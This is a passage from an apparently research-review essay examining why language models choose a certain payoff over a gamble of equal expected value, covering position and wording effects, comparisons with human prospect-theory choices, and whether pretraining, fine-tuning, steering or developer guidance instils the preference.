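Swapping the order changed nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, so these models don't break ties by position. This is the best evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash prefer the sure 10 because of the options themselves.

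The paper calls Claude Opus 5 "substantially more stable than the other models", but its table shows that Opus is the least stable. Opus has the highest number in every row, and higher numbers mean larger shifts. The mistake probably arose because the measure is called "stability" but measures instability.

Opus's switching point was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself with the order balanced. If the shift of 0.95 tokens is centered on that point, its switching points in the two orders would be about 8.6 and 9.6. It would then usually take a sure 9 in only one order but a sure 10 in both, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that Opus breaks ties by position.

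### Rewording the options

Some rewordings in the token game put the options in a table or in computer code, and others used the language of a lawyer, a drill sergeant or a film noir detective. One replaced "Receive exactly 10 Tokens" with "100% chance of receiving 10 Tokens", which tests whether models respond to a word like "exactly". The extra sentences included a fact about the Atlantic Ocean and a claim that most people choose the certain amount.

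However, the figures for rewordings and extra sentences leave out the 20% of versions that deviated most, about seven rewordings and six sentences. Any of these could have changed the choice at the tie. They may well include the most interesting versions, such as the instruction to maximise tokens or the statement that most people choose the uncertain option.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they calculate expected values, which don't change with the wording of the question. This explains their stability when one option has the higher expected value, but not when the two are tied, because the calculation then favours neither. A model that still takes the sure 10 in every version needs a second rule that is also unaffected by wording.

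The same paper has some evidence that other rules can be this stable. In three realistic scenarios where a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording moved the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were cautious in these scenarios and far from maximising expected value. In three others, where the bad outcome was just a lower number, rewording moved the switching point by 0.15 to 0.24. The paper's tentative explanation is that answers are stable when a single rule clearly applies.

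Wording had a much larger effect on some of the small models in the portfolio experiment. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with two other prompts, one of which gave each option as a line of figures. With the original prompt, Llama 3.1 8B needed about 3.5 percentage points of extra return to accept a standard deviation of 20% instead of 10%. With the line of figures, the model needed only about 0.05 points, which makes it almost risk-neutral. Gemma 4 needed between 1.5 and 1.7 points with all three prompts.

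Replacing numbers with words creates a further problem. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful" in seven models. They first found the percentage each model treated as equal to each phrase, by offering the same prize with either a stated probability or the phrase. They then replaced the probabilities in 35 pairs of lotteries with phrases the model treated as roughly equivalent, and asked each question 256 times.

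The estimated risk attitudes changed even though the meanings matched. The parameter for risk preference stayed fairly stable in most models, but the weight they gave to losses and the way they distorted probabilities shifted more. Smaller models were the least stable. Prospect theory described the choices of two of the seven models poorly even with numbers, so their estimated risk attitudes meant little.

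Ties are especially sensitive to how a prompt words probabilities. If a prompt offers a sure $50 or an "uncertain" chance of $100, the expected values are equal only if the model takes "uncertain" to mean exactly 50%. If it takes the word to mean 45%, the gamble is worth $45, and a model that takes the sure $50 is just choosing the higher expected value. A test that uses ties should therefore state probabilities as numbers.

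### Controls for a test at a tie

A sound test should show every choice in both orders and report the results for each order separately, so that readers can estimate how much of the preference comes from position. In each order, the share p of sure choices corresponds to a gap in scores of ln(p / (1 − p)). Half the sum of the two gaps is the preference for the sure option, and half their difference is the advantage of being listed first.

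Suppose a model takes the sure option 95% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. At a temperature of 1, the gaps are 2.94 and 0.41, so the preference is about 1.7 points and the bonus about 1.3. Without the bonus, the model would take the sure option 84% of the time, compared with the 77.5% that a simple average gives. The method fails if a share is 0% or 100%, because the gap is then infinite, but the shares alone are usually clear enough in such cases.

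Labels need to vary independently of order. If A always comes first, swapping the options can't show whether a model favours the letter or the position. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, describes this as an open dispute. Some experiments it cites found that the label matters more, and one found a preference for A in 43 models even after researchers randomised the order. Buchanan and Foster, by contrast, tried random labels and found no meaningful difference.

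Two papers give good examples of how to control for order, labels or wording. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) repeats every experiment with seven pairs of labels, including numbers, words and symbols. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives the options random names, shows them in both orders and words each question in four ways.

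Giving a model two identical options measures the effect of position and labels, because the options differ in nothing else. Researchers should test both a sure 50 against another sure 50 and a coin flip for 100 against the same coin flip, since position could matter more when the options are longer or more complicated.

Finally, the test should improve each option slightly in turn. A better gamble separates tie-breaking from clear risk aversion, as explained earlier. A better sure option is also useful, because a model that still picks the first option when the choice is between a sure 51 and a gamble worth 50 isn't comparing the amounts properly. These are the choices that four kinds of model would make:

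| Choice | Breaks ties by certainty | Breaks ties by position | Clearly risk-averse | Always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 50, then coin flip for 100 | sure 50 | sure 50 | sure 50 | sure 50 |
| Coin flip for 100, then sure 50 | sure 50 | coin flip | sure 50 | coin flip |
| Sure 51 or coin flip for 100, in either order | sure 51 | sure 51 | sure 51 | first option |
| Sure 50 or coin flip for 102, in either order | coin flip | coin flip | sure 50 | first option |
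| Sure 50 or sure 50 | either | first option | either | first option |

The tie and the two improved versions need 36 prompts to cover two orders, two ways of assigning the labels and three wordings. The two identical pairs need only 12 more, because swapping identical options doesn't change the prompt. At 50 replies per prompt, the full set takes 2,400 replies per model, fewer than the roughly 2,700 choices that Marks and Vollberg collected from each model in their main condition.

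## Whether the preference is copied from human writing

A base model learns to predict text written mostly by people. People usually take a sure gain over a gamble with the same expected value, so a language model may take the certain 10 tokens because the people in its training data would.

If models copy the preference from human writing, base models should already prefer the sure option. Models should also reproduce the rest of the human pattern, including the cases in which people reject the sure option. The second prediction is easier to test because psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often prefer to gamble when the outcomes are losses.

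### What people choose at exact ties

In Problems 11 and 12 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, the two options have equal expected values, but most people chose the sure one only when the choice was between gains. One group of about 70 people imagined that they had received 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then chose between a sure gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000. A second group of about the same size imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. FA Magazine reports that 84% of the first group took the sure gain, but 69% of the second group took the gamble.

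The two problems are identical in money terms, since in both the sure option leaves a person 1,500 better off and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 better off. A chooser that breaks ties by certainty takes the sure option both times, and so does a chooser with a concave utility function for total wealth. The switch from certainty to gambling is called the reflection effect. *Prospect Theory* reports that the researchers used two versions of each problem, with the left and right positions reversed, so the order of the options can't explain the switch.

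Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge changes from a reference point, and that each additional unit gained or lost matters less to them. They later estimated that a typical person values a gain of x at about x^0.88. A gain of 500 is then worth 237 and a gain of 1,000 is worth 437. A 50% chance of gaining 1,000 is worth half of 437, or 218, so the sure gain of 500 is better. For losses, the same values are negative, so the sure loss (−237) is worse than the gamble (−218).

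People also give losses about 2.25 times as much weight as gains. This doesn't affect a choice between two options that contain only losses, because it multiplies both by the same amount. But in a mixed gamble, such as a coin flip to win or lose £5, it makes people prefer a certain £0.

The effect also appears in choices that don't involve money. In a problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a disease threatens 600 people. Most respondents preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another 155 people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, and 78% chose the gamble.

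With very small probabilities, the human pattern turns around. Most people prefer a 0.1% chance of 5,000 to a sure 5, and most prefer a sure loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. These are exact ties too, and they resemble buying a lottery ticket and buying insurance. The human pattern is therefore quite different from a general liking for certainty:

| Options with equal expected values | Most people | A chooser that breaks ties by certainty |
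|---|---|---|
| Gain 500, or 50% chance of gaining 1,000 | sure gain | sure gain |
| Lose 500, or 50% chance of losing 1,000 | gamble | sure loss |
| Gain 5, or 0.1% chance of gaining 5,000 | gamble | sure gain |
| Lose 5, or 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | sure loss | sure loss |

### Models answering the original questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models from 2022 to 2024 sixteen questions that psychologists had used to study people. Two of the questions were the pairs in the table above. The researchers asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. These are the results for the four models that the researchers used as benchmarks, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta:

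| Model | 50% pair: human pattern | 50% pair: sure option both times | 0.1% pair: human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Three of the four models seem to match the human pattern perfectly on the 50% pair, but none of the 400 replies matched it on the 0.1% pair. In 92% of its replies to the 0.1% pair, GPT-4 gave the answer that Bini and colleagues classify as rational. For the 50% pair, "rational" meant taking the sure option both times. If it meant the same for the 0.1% pair, GPT-4 chose certainty for both gains and losses in those replies.

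The perfect scores on the 50% pair are also somewhat suspicious. If 84% of people take the sure gain, 69% gamble on the loss, and the two choices are unrelated, only about 58% would do both. The low temperature could explain part of the difference. But these are some of the best-known questions in psychology, and the wording was nearly the same as in the original, so a model could have learned the published result without learning to choose like a person.

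The format made the experiment even easier to recognise. Kahneman and Tversky gave the two problems to different groups, but the models saw both in a single prompt, with an instruction to treat them as separate.

The gamble was always option A and the sure option was always B. The three models that reversed answered B and then A, so position bias can't account for the change. Llama 3 70B answered B both times, so it may have preferred either certainty or the second option.

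In a further test, the researchers told the models to think like rational investors. In one version, they added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions based on prospect theory, the summary lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Human-like answers rose by about 20 points, although that estimate is less certain. The summary seems to have made the models follow the human pattern, despite the instruction to avoid it. This is an effect of the prompt, not of training, but it makes it more plausible that similar text in the training data also influences them.

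### Ties in unfamiliar scenarios

New scenarios reduce the problem of memorised answers. Payne (2025) wrote seven for *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, including a company merger, a championship game and a border dispute. Each had a version about gains and a version about losses. The model always had three options: 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. All three have an expected value of 0.5 points.

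Five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered each version 25 times. This is how often they took the sure option:

| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Company merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
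| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Four scenarios show the human pattern, two show little difference and one shows the opposite. Payne concludes that models have absorbed from language both human habits of judgement and the contexts in which each habit applies. He argues that a model that had only memorised "gamble when losing" would have followed that rule in every scenario.

The largest effect has a simpler explanation. In the loss version of the championship game, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. Half a point is useless to a coach in that position, while the riskiest option at least offers a chance of more. GPT-4o gave this reason in a published reply. Someone who cares only about winning would gamble here even without a reflection effect. The geopolitical options have a similar problem because the points leave out consequences such as the casualties of a military operation,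 so options tied in points may not be equally good to a national leader.

The losses in Payne's scenarios weren't quite losses either. In Problem 12, people chose between losing 500 and possibly losing 1,000. The loss versions of Payne's civilian scenarios offered a chance to prevent a decline, so no option could make things worse. In the geopolitical scenarios, both versions offered points of control over territory or trade routes and differed mainly in the story around them. The sure option was also listed first every time. These results show that a story can change how a model breaks a tie, but they are weak evidence about real losses.

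Payne also removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same three options in mathematical notation. When the models could say they were indifferent, they did so in 396 of 400 replies. When they had to pick one option, they chose the certain one in all 399 valid replies, whether the starting point was zero or below zero.

The notation defined every outcome as a change from the starting point, and all the changes were zero or positive. A person who read it carefully might also have seen only gains and taken the sure option, so the apparent preference for certainty without the reversal seen in people may not be a real difference from human behavior.

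### Separate estimates for gains and losses

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, did use real losses. They had Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, choose between gambles and certain payoffs in three settings: gains only, losses only, and a mixture of the two. The amounts ranged from 20 to 200, and the model faced each choice 100 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers then fitted the same kind of formula that describes people:

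| | People | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for gains | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| Exponent for losses | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Weight of losses compared with gains | 2.25 | 1.54 |

They report only these estimates and two more for how the model weighs probabilities, so we have to calculate what the formula implies when expected values are equal. A 50% chance of gaining 100 is equivalent to a sure gain of about 52, so the model should narrowly prefer the gamble to a sure 50. A 50% chance of losing 100 is equivalent to a sure loss of about 46, so the model should also gamble rather than accept a sure loss of 50. Gambling in both cases would match neither the human pattern nor a preference for certainty.

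The estimates for losses don't seem reliable, though. When the researchers told the model it was a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, its estimated weight on losses fell from 1.54 to 0.80, which means losses counted for less than gains. A first name shouldn't reverse an attitude to losses. The loss estimates for the two names are also identical round numbers, which suggests the fitting procedure may have stopped at a preset limit. Corazzini and colleagues still describe the model as mildly loss-averse. The estimates for gains barely changed with the name, so the finding that Qwen is close to risk-neutral for gains is more reliable.

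More recent models differ from one another. Marks and Vollberg's pooled results for Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 would fit a human reversal, but GPT-5-nano chose the gamble in too few ties to be following that pattern strictly.

### Asking models to imitate particular people

If models have learned how people choose, their choices should match a particular person's when a prompt asks them to answer as that person. Song, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), using survey data from 1,307 people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income, and had the models answer the same nine or ten lottery questions as if they were that person.

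To measure risk aversion, they used the utility function u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r is 0 for a risk-neutral chooser and rises with risk aversion. These are the average estimates of r:

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The differences in risk aversion are large. One gamble in the Sydney survey was a coin flip for 0.5 or 20, with an expected value of 10.25. The average r of the Sydney respondents implies a value of about 7.3 for this gamble, while o1-mini's r implies about 5.6 and GPT-4o's about 1.7.

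The models were more risk-averse than the people in seven of the eight comparisons, all except o1-mini in Hong Kong. GPT-4o and o1-mini produced similarly shaped distributions in every city, while the real distributions varied more. Prompting in Chinese instead of English moved the estimates further from the real ones in both cities where the researchers tried it.

None of the lotteries offered options with exactly equal expected values, so these results concern risk aversion in general. They suggest that the two models had learned that people dislike risk but overestimated how much. Mikaelson and colleagues' token game provides similar evidence, since several models chose certainty over a higher expected value only or mainly when they were choosing for a person.

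### Larger amounts of money

People tend to become more cautious as the stakes rise. To see whether models do too, Mikaelson and colleagues offered them a coin flip that paid either 50% less or 50% more than its average, and increased the average from $10 to $10 million. For each gamble they used 41 sure amounts, only one of which was an exact tie, and asked about each amount 50 times. This is the approximate risk premium as a share of the gamble's expected value:

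| Model | $10 average | $10 million average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | close to 0% | close to 0% |

The largest gamble pays $5 million or $15 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead, giving up $2.4 million on average. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every amount.

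Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the four frontier models become more cautious as the stakes rise. The models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, since people in experiments with real payments gave up a larger share of the expected value when the stakes were higher. Or post-training may have taught the models to be more careful when a decision has larger consequences.

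Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B also learned from human text and went through post-training. Supporters of the first explanation could reply that more capable models learn human patterns more fully, and Bini and colleagues have some evidence for this. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 mostly gave the human answer to one, the small but newer Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. However, people's caution grows especially when the money is real. The models' money was imaginary, so if the frontier models are copying people, they are copying how people behave with real money at stake.

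The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that GPT-5.6 Sol uses certainty only to break ties, because such a rule can't produce an 8% premium at $10 million. The model may follow different rules at different stakes. Alternatively, it may have a single aversion to risk that grows with the amount and is too weak to measure at $10. That aversion could still lead it to choose the sure option in a $10 tie, without a separate tie-breaking rule.

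### A human answer from a different procedure

Even when a model gives the same answer as a person, it may have reached that answer in a different way. The *St. Petersburg game*, a puzzle from the 18th century, provides a good example. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible flip adds $1 to the expected value:

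½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The game's expected value is infinite, so someone who considered only expected value would pay any price to play. People typically offer only a few dollars.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them named a finite amount, and the median across all the models was $10. When the prompt told them to work out the expected value first, 23 of the 28 still made a finite bid, so they weren't simply unable to calculate it.

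The researchers then limited the game to 20 flips, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if none landed heads. This made the expected value $21, with $20 from the flips and $1 from the final prize. At the same temperature, they classified 26 of the 28 models as following the mathematics, and nearly all of those bid exactly $21.

The limited game can never pay more than the original and sometimes pays less, so nobody should offer more for it. Yet a typical model bid about $10 for the original game and $21 for the limited one. A cautious person would offer a small amount for both. When the expected value was finite, the models seem to have calculated it and bid that amount. When it was infinite, they bid a modest amount instead, perhaps because they had learned that people do.

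Telling the models to imagine that they were human made their behaviour only slightly more human-like. The researchers made 112 comparisons of the models' behaviour across four variations of the game. The instruction raised the number of human-like patterns from 13 to 27, but 73 of the 112 stayed the same.

Like any stated price, a bid of $21 doesn't show how a model would choose between options with equal expected values. But the experiment is a reason not to infer too much from a model's choice of the certain 10 tokens. People may choose them because each extra token matters less to them, while a model may calculate that the options are equal and then apply a separate rule. Both procedures lead to the same choice, so distinguishing them requires variations on the problem, such as losses or tiny probabilities.

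### Copying what people choose or what they recommend

Copying human writing could also mean following the advice in it, which can differ from what people choose. Finance textbooks teach that an investor choosing between two investments with the same expected return should take the less variable one. Payne mentions the proverb that a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush. The choice between a sure amount and a coin flip for double is also a standard textbook example, and Song and colleagues use a guaranteed $50 and a 50% chance of $100 to explain risk aversion.

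A model that had learned the textbook rule of taking the sure option when expected values are equal would do so for gains, losses and tiny probabilities. If a model still takes the sure option for losses, that is evidence against copying people's choices, but not against copying their advice. It is therefore difficult to rule out that the preference was copied from human writing. A model that takes the sure option at every tie could have learned the rule from a textbook, acquired it in post-training or worked it out during its reasoning.

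Base models would provide a more direct test, because they haven't been through post-training and can be made to answer without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues tested three Qwen base models, but these named prices for the St. Petersburg game and didn't choose between options of equal value. Marks and Vollberg's only base model did make choices, but with prompts that they later corrected and could not run again, so its results don't cleanly measure how base models choose at ties.

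The results of such a test would depend heavily on its wording, because a base model continues whatever document it sees. It might choose the gamble when continuing a story and the sure option when continuing a finance exam. To find out which tendency is stronger, researchers could put the four ties from the table of human choices into many kinds of text, with new amounts and wording. A model that had learned what people choose would take the sure option in two of the four ties, while one that had learned what textbooks recommend would take it in all four.

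## Whether post-training instils the preference

If post-training makes models prefer the sure 10 tokens, an assistant should choose the sure option more often than its base model does when the expected values are equal. The strength of the preference should also differ between developers, because they train their assistants differently. The comparison with the base model is the better test, because developers also use different pretraining data, which could make their models differ even without post-training.

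### Base models and their assistant versions

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared two base models with their *instruction-tuned* versions, which have learned to follow instructions. They started with a 13-question survey from personal finance, in which a lower total means more caution and 23 to 28 points is average:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for caution | Prompt asks for boldness |
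|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |

With a neutral prompt, the instruction-tuned versions were slightly more cautious, scoring about 2 and 4 points lower. Asking for boldness instead of caution moved the Llama base model's score by about 10 points and that of its instruction-tuned version by 27. Post-training seems to have made these models much better at adopting whatever risk attitude the prompt asks for, and only a little more cautious by default.

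The survey doesn't isolate choices between options with equal expected values. One question offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The cash has the lowest expected value and the 5% chance has the highest, at $5,000. A model that used certainty only to break ties would take the 5% chance and get the most risk-seeking score possible.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models 10,000 pairs of gambles with equal expected values and different variances. Neither gamble was certain, so these choices could have shown whether post-training creates a preference for less variation. But they report only how well various utility formulas predicted the choices, not how often each model took the less variable gamble. The best formula predicted 64% of the Llama base model's choices and 83% of the instruction-tuned version's. That suggests the instruction-tuned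 version chose more systematically, but a consistent preference for the more variable gamble could produce the same figure.

The fitted formulas give a better hint about direction, because in Llama they show a clear aversion to risk only after instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned model's estimated risk aversion is 3.5, with an interval from 3.4 to 3.6. A chooser with that level of risk aversion would value a coin flip for $200 or $600 at about $257, although it is worth $400 on average. The base model's estimate is 0.9, with an interval from 0 to 1.9. That interval is almost the same as the range the researchers assumed before seeing any choices, so the base model's answers contained hardly any information about its attitude to risk.

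There are several reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The base and instruction-tuned models got different prompts, which could explain some of the difference. The fitting procedure also looks unreliable. A simpler formula in the paper ranks gambles in exactly the same order as the best formula when both use the same risk-aversion number, yet on pairs with unequal expected values it predicted only 56% of the instruction-tuned Llama's choices, while the best formula predicted 94%. The fitting must have caused that gap, so it may also partly explain the poor fits for base models. For most formulas, the published accuracies for the two Qwen models are identical to the second decimal place. Two different models would almost never produce that, so there is probably a copying error, which leaves only the Llama models to compare.

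The paper's abstract also mentions models trained with human feedback. According to the paper, the instruction-tuned Qwen learned to match human preferences. The paper doesn't describe the two remaining models, a mathematics model and a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as trained on human ratings. The results therefore can't separate the effect of example replies from the effect of human ratings.

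### Training on helpful, honest and harmless replies

More specifically, safety training may make models cautious about everything, including money. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested this by further training five existing assistants, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, on 178 questions paired with helpful, honest or harmless replies, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb.

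A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models remained more cautious even when a prompt told them to love risk. This is good evidence that post-training can change how a model gambles without teaching it about gambles. It doesn't show where the original preference came from, because all five models were already assistants.

Most of the tasks measured general risk aversion. In one, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar bet gains 0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 = 0.155 dollars on average, so betting less than $10 gives up expected value. A model that used certainty only to break ties would bet all $10.

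Another task does contain a tie. The model picks one of six options, a sure 28 or one of five increasingly risky coin flips, which are scored from 1 for the safest to 6 for the riskiest. The two riskiest are a coin flip for 12 or 60 and one for 2 or 70, and both are worth 36 on average. A model that switched from the riskiest to the second riskiest would score one point lower without giving up any expected value. Part of a measured fall in risk appetite could therefore be a change in how the model breaks ties. Comparing how often models picked each of these two options before and after training would show whether that happened.

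The 2024 version of the experiment comes much closer to the question because every bet from $0 to $10 had the same expected value. Each bet had an equal chance of doubling or disappearing. A version of Mistral that the researchers considered unaligned bet $6.98 on average. After training on harmless replies alone, it bet exactly $5 in all 100 replies. After training on all three kinds, it bet $1.82.

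At exact ties, a small amount of training moved this model from mostly gambling to mostly keeping its money. This is the most direct evidence that post-training can produce the preference, but it comes from only one small model. A risk-averse model would also bet little, so the result doesn't show whether the training created a tie-breaking rule or a general dislike of risk. The steady $5 bet is also hard to interpret, because a model with a firm preference for certainty would bet nothing. The model may bet half just because that seems least likely to be wrong.

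### Differences between developers

If each developer's training left its own mark, models from the same company should resemble each other. These are Buchanan and Foster's estimates of β, the number that rises with risk aversion in their portfolio experiment:

| Developer | Estimated risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B 0.003, Qwen3 14B 0.003 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku 0.004, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.005 |
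| Google | Gemma 4 31B 0.004, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.004, Gemma 2 9B 0.008 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini 0.004, GPT-4o 0.007 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 0.005, Llama 3.1 8B 0.009 |
| Mistral AI | Ministral 3 8B 0.011 |

The estimates for Alibaba's two models are similar, as are those for Anthropic's, but estimates vary by a factor of almost two among Google's models, and likewise among OpenAI's and Meta's. Among newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than Claude Sonnet 5 in the token game. Ouyang and colleagues also found that models from one family can differ strongly. Models from the same developer don't seem to share an attitude to risk, or if they do, differences in size and generation obscure it.

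These figures also provide little evidence about ties. The portfolios in the experiment form 14,365 possible pairs, of which 765 have equal average returns. Buchanan and Foster dropped 769 pairs before choosing their test questions, and the counts add up only if these were the 765 ties plus four pairs that were unusable for another reason.

### Training a model to a chosen risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also tried to set the risk attitude of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how far apart the model's scores for "A" and "B" would be if it had a particular β. They then adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between this target gap and the actual one. They trained one copy towards near risk neutrality and another towards moderate risk aversion.

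On new pairs, both copies came very close to their targets. The first three rows below come from the paper's estimates or follow from them, and the fourth is a prediction for a tie between portfolios with standard deviations of 10% and 20%:

| | Original model | Near-neutral copy | Risk-averse copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target β | none | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Measured β | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
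| Share of the more popular letter, identical portfolios | 58% | 50% | 51% |
| Predicted share of safer choices at a tie | 53% | 51% | 73% |

The last row is surprising because the risk-averse copy is only half as risk-averse as the original model, yet it should take the safer portfolio at a tie far more often. This is because fine-tuning also made the copy's scores respond about 18 times as strongly to differences in value. The original model is considerably risk-averse, but its choices are so noisy that this barely shows at a tie.

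This suggests that post-training could strengthen the preference without adding any caution. A base model might lean slightly towards the safer option, perhaps because of human writing, but choose almost at random. If post-training makes its choices more decisive, the same leaning becomes a strong preference at ties. The rise from 64% to 83% predictable choices in Llama would fit this, although the problems with that comparison apply here too.

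Wang and colleagues also trained models towards chosen risk attitudes. Their better method, *direct preference optimisation*, raises the probability of the letter labelling the option that a chooser with the target attitude would pick, relative to the probability of the other letter. After training, the models' choices matched the target chooser's on about 85% to 98% of new pairs. The method worked on base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so a model can acquire a risk attitude without first being trained as an assistant. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't help.

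The trained attitudes carried over only partly to other questions. The instruction-tuned Llama's survey score rose from 25.6 to 28.9 after training towards a risk-seeking target, and Qwen's rose from 22.7 to 28.1. On a separate questionnaire about risky behaviour, the differences between trained copies of Qwen were largest for financial risks and smaller for ethical, social, recreational and health risks. The researchers think this is because the training consisted almost entirely of financial lotteries.

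### Steering a model's internal activity

A model's risk attitude can also change without any training. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* changes it in Gemma 2 9B, an assistant model from Google, by altering the model's internal activity while it answers.

To find out what to alter, the researchers first had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they kept the gamble it picked and replaced the other with a random new one, so the gambles it favoured stayed longest. They then looked for the pattern of internal activity that best predicted how much the model favoured a gamble. Adding this pattern made the model gamble more, and subtracting it made it gamble less. A pattern based on the difference between words like "danger" and words like "safety" had little effect on its choices.

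Two of the four test choices were exact ties. One was between a sure $5 and a 5% chance of $100, and the other was the same choice with losses. The main measure of the effect averages these with the other two, so it doesn't show how much steering affected the model on ties alone.

The smaller Gemma 2 2B took the gamble every time in all four choices, including both ties, and steering couldn't change that. The researchers treated this result as a nuisance, but it suggests that post-training doesn't give every assistant a preference for certainty. However, the published prompt lists the gamble as option A, so this model may simply have preferred the first option.

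The experiment shows that Gemma 2 9B has internal activity linked to its choices between gambles, but it doesn't show when that activity developed. Running the same search on the base model would help answer that. If the same pattern predicted the base model's choices, post-training probably didn't create it.

### Written guidance on caution

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, and use them in training. Under both, models should be careful with actions that could do serious or lasting damage. This matters most when a model works as an agent and can delete files or spend money.

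Such guidance could affect how a model handles ties in two ways. The model might learn a tie-breaking rule, taking the more cautious action only when two actions are otherwise equally good, or it might learn risk aversion, giving up some expected value for caution.

But the reasons for caution with real actions mostly don't apply to the token game. An agent deciding whether to delete a folder doesn't know the probability that someone needs it. It can't undo the deletion, but it can wait and ask. In the token game, the prompt gives the probabilities, the worst outcome is getting nothing, and there is no one to ask. A model that took the sure 10 because of guidance about deleting files would be applying that guidance far outside its purpose.

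Training a model on one kind of behaviour sometimes changes how it behaves in another. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, training on polite and harmless conversations changed how much models bet. The lottery training by Wang and colleagues is evidence against such generalisation, since it affected financial risks more than others. It is therefore plausible that guidance on actions also affects how models gamble, but the size of the effect is unknown.

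One company's wording can't be the whole explanation, because the models with the clearest preference for certainty at ties in Marks and Vollberg's gambling task came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Moonshot. For wording to explain the preference in all of these models, each company's documents would need to have had a similar effect. A developer could test the effect of its own document by training two copies of a base model, one with the passages on caution and one without, and comparing their choices at ties.

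### Learning to avoid the gamble by trial and error

A learner can come to prefer the sure option without being taught to be cautious, and even without disliking risk. The organisation theorist James March showed this with simulated learners in *Learning to Be Risk Averse* (1996). Jerker Denrell and March later called it the *hot stove effect*, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

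Suppose a learner that doesn't know the probabilities repeatedly chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a coin flip for 0 or 2. It tries the coin flip first, then takes whichever option has the higher average reward so far, staying with the coin flip if the averages are equal.

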